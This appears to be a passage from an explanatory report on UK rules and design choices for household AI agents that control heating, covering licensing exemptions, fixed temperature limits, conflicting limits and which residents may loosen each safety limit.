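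Firms that contract with consumers must also treat them fairly, recommend suitable services and take extra care with people in vulnerable situations. The regulator, Ofgem, has published guidance on this, but only the licence conditions are binding.

Many household agents may not need a licence. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the government has proposed an exemption for companies that control appliances only for the consumer's benefit and provide no services to the grid or to wholesale traders. An agent that only cuts one family's bill would probably qualify. This makes sense if the main aim is to protect the electricity system, but a cold bedroom is equally dangerous whether or not the agent serves the grid. The duties on the appliance itself would still apply.

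At the end of 2026, these extra protections are not yet in force. In July, the UK government expected both sets of rules to reach Parliament later in the year (*Clean Flexibility Roadmap*, 2026). Even on that timetable, the heating requirements would start on 31 December 2027, and companies wouldn't need a licence until March 2028.

### The objection to fixed numbers

Ade argues that policies built around a minimum temperature cause vulnerable people needless distress. A healthy adult who sleeps well at 15 °C doesn't need a machine to enforce a minimum of 18 °C, and someone who is short of money may resent paying for the extra heat. A single number also doesn't account for blankets, humidity or how long the cold lasts.

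Most of this objection disappears if the limit applies only to the agent. The agent may not let the bedroom fall below 18 °C on its own initiative, but the person who sleeps there can turn the heating down whenever they like. Uncertainty about the exact threshold also matters less, because if the danger starts at 16 °C, stopping at 18 °C costs the household only a little money. The British safety clause goes further and would let an appliance refuse a resident's command. That power should cover only clear dangers, such as a fault that could start a fire.

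Fixed limits can also conflict. If one thermostat controls both the grandmother's room, which must stay above 20 °C, and the nursery, which must stay below 20 °C, no setpoint satisfies both limits. Choosing between them is a medical decision that the agent should not make, so it should report the conflict and suggest a solution, such as a small heater for the grandmother's room.

A list of fixed limits covers only the hazards somebody thought of, and nobody had thought of Nora's fish. A general cap on how much and for how long the agent may change a room's conditions without asking would help, because most hidden hazards do damage only after a large or long change. A cap of 2 °C for three hours, for example, would protect many pets, plants and medicines that the agent doesn't know about. But the agent could still do harm by switching off an unlisted smart plug behind a fish tank.

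### Who may loosen a limit

Manufacturers should supply the basic limits and switch them on by default, because a family shouldn't have to know about *Legionella* to be safe from it. Residents can add their own, such as a lower maximum temperature in the room of someone whose medication makes heat dangerous.

An informed resident should be able to loosen some of these limits. The agent should ask the person who would suffer if the decision turned out badly, who often isn't the account holder.

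| Limit | Who could be harmed | Who may loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in an adult's own bedroom | That adult | That adult |
| Temperature in rooms a frail relative uses | The relative | The relative |
| Temperature in the nursery | The child | A parent, within a wider fixed range |
| Frost protection | The building's owner and neighbours | The owner, if neighbours aren't at risk |
| Power to a medical device | The patient | The patient, after medical advice |
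| Smoke and gas alarms | Everyone in the building | Nobody, through the agent |

Rangila and colleagues' system sorts settings by how hard they are to change, not by whom they affect. For example, any resident can freely adjust quiet hours, even one who isn't trying to sleep. That is tolerable for noise, but if any resident could change a frail relative's temperature limit in the same way, one person could accept a risk on another's behalf.

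Family members don't always consent freely. A grandmother who depends on her son may agree to a warmer room because she doesn't want to be a burden. The agent can't remove that pressure, but it can make her agreement easy to withdraw. She should be able to restore the original limit alone, at any time and without giving a reason, and any looser setting should expire after a few days unless she renews it. She also needs a way to restore the limit without the app, such as a button in her room or a spoken request.

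If the relative can't make the decision, perhaps because of dementia, their caregiver should decide. If the caregiver also pays the electricity bill, the agent should keep the limit in place until someone who doesn't benefit from the savings, such as a doctor or nurse, agrees to the change.
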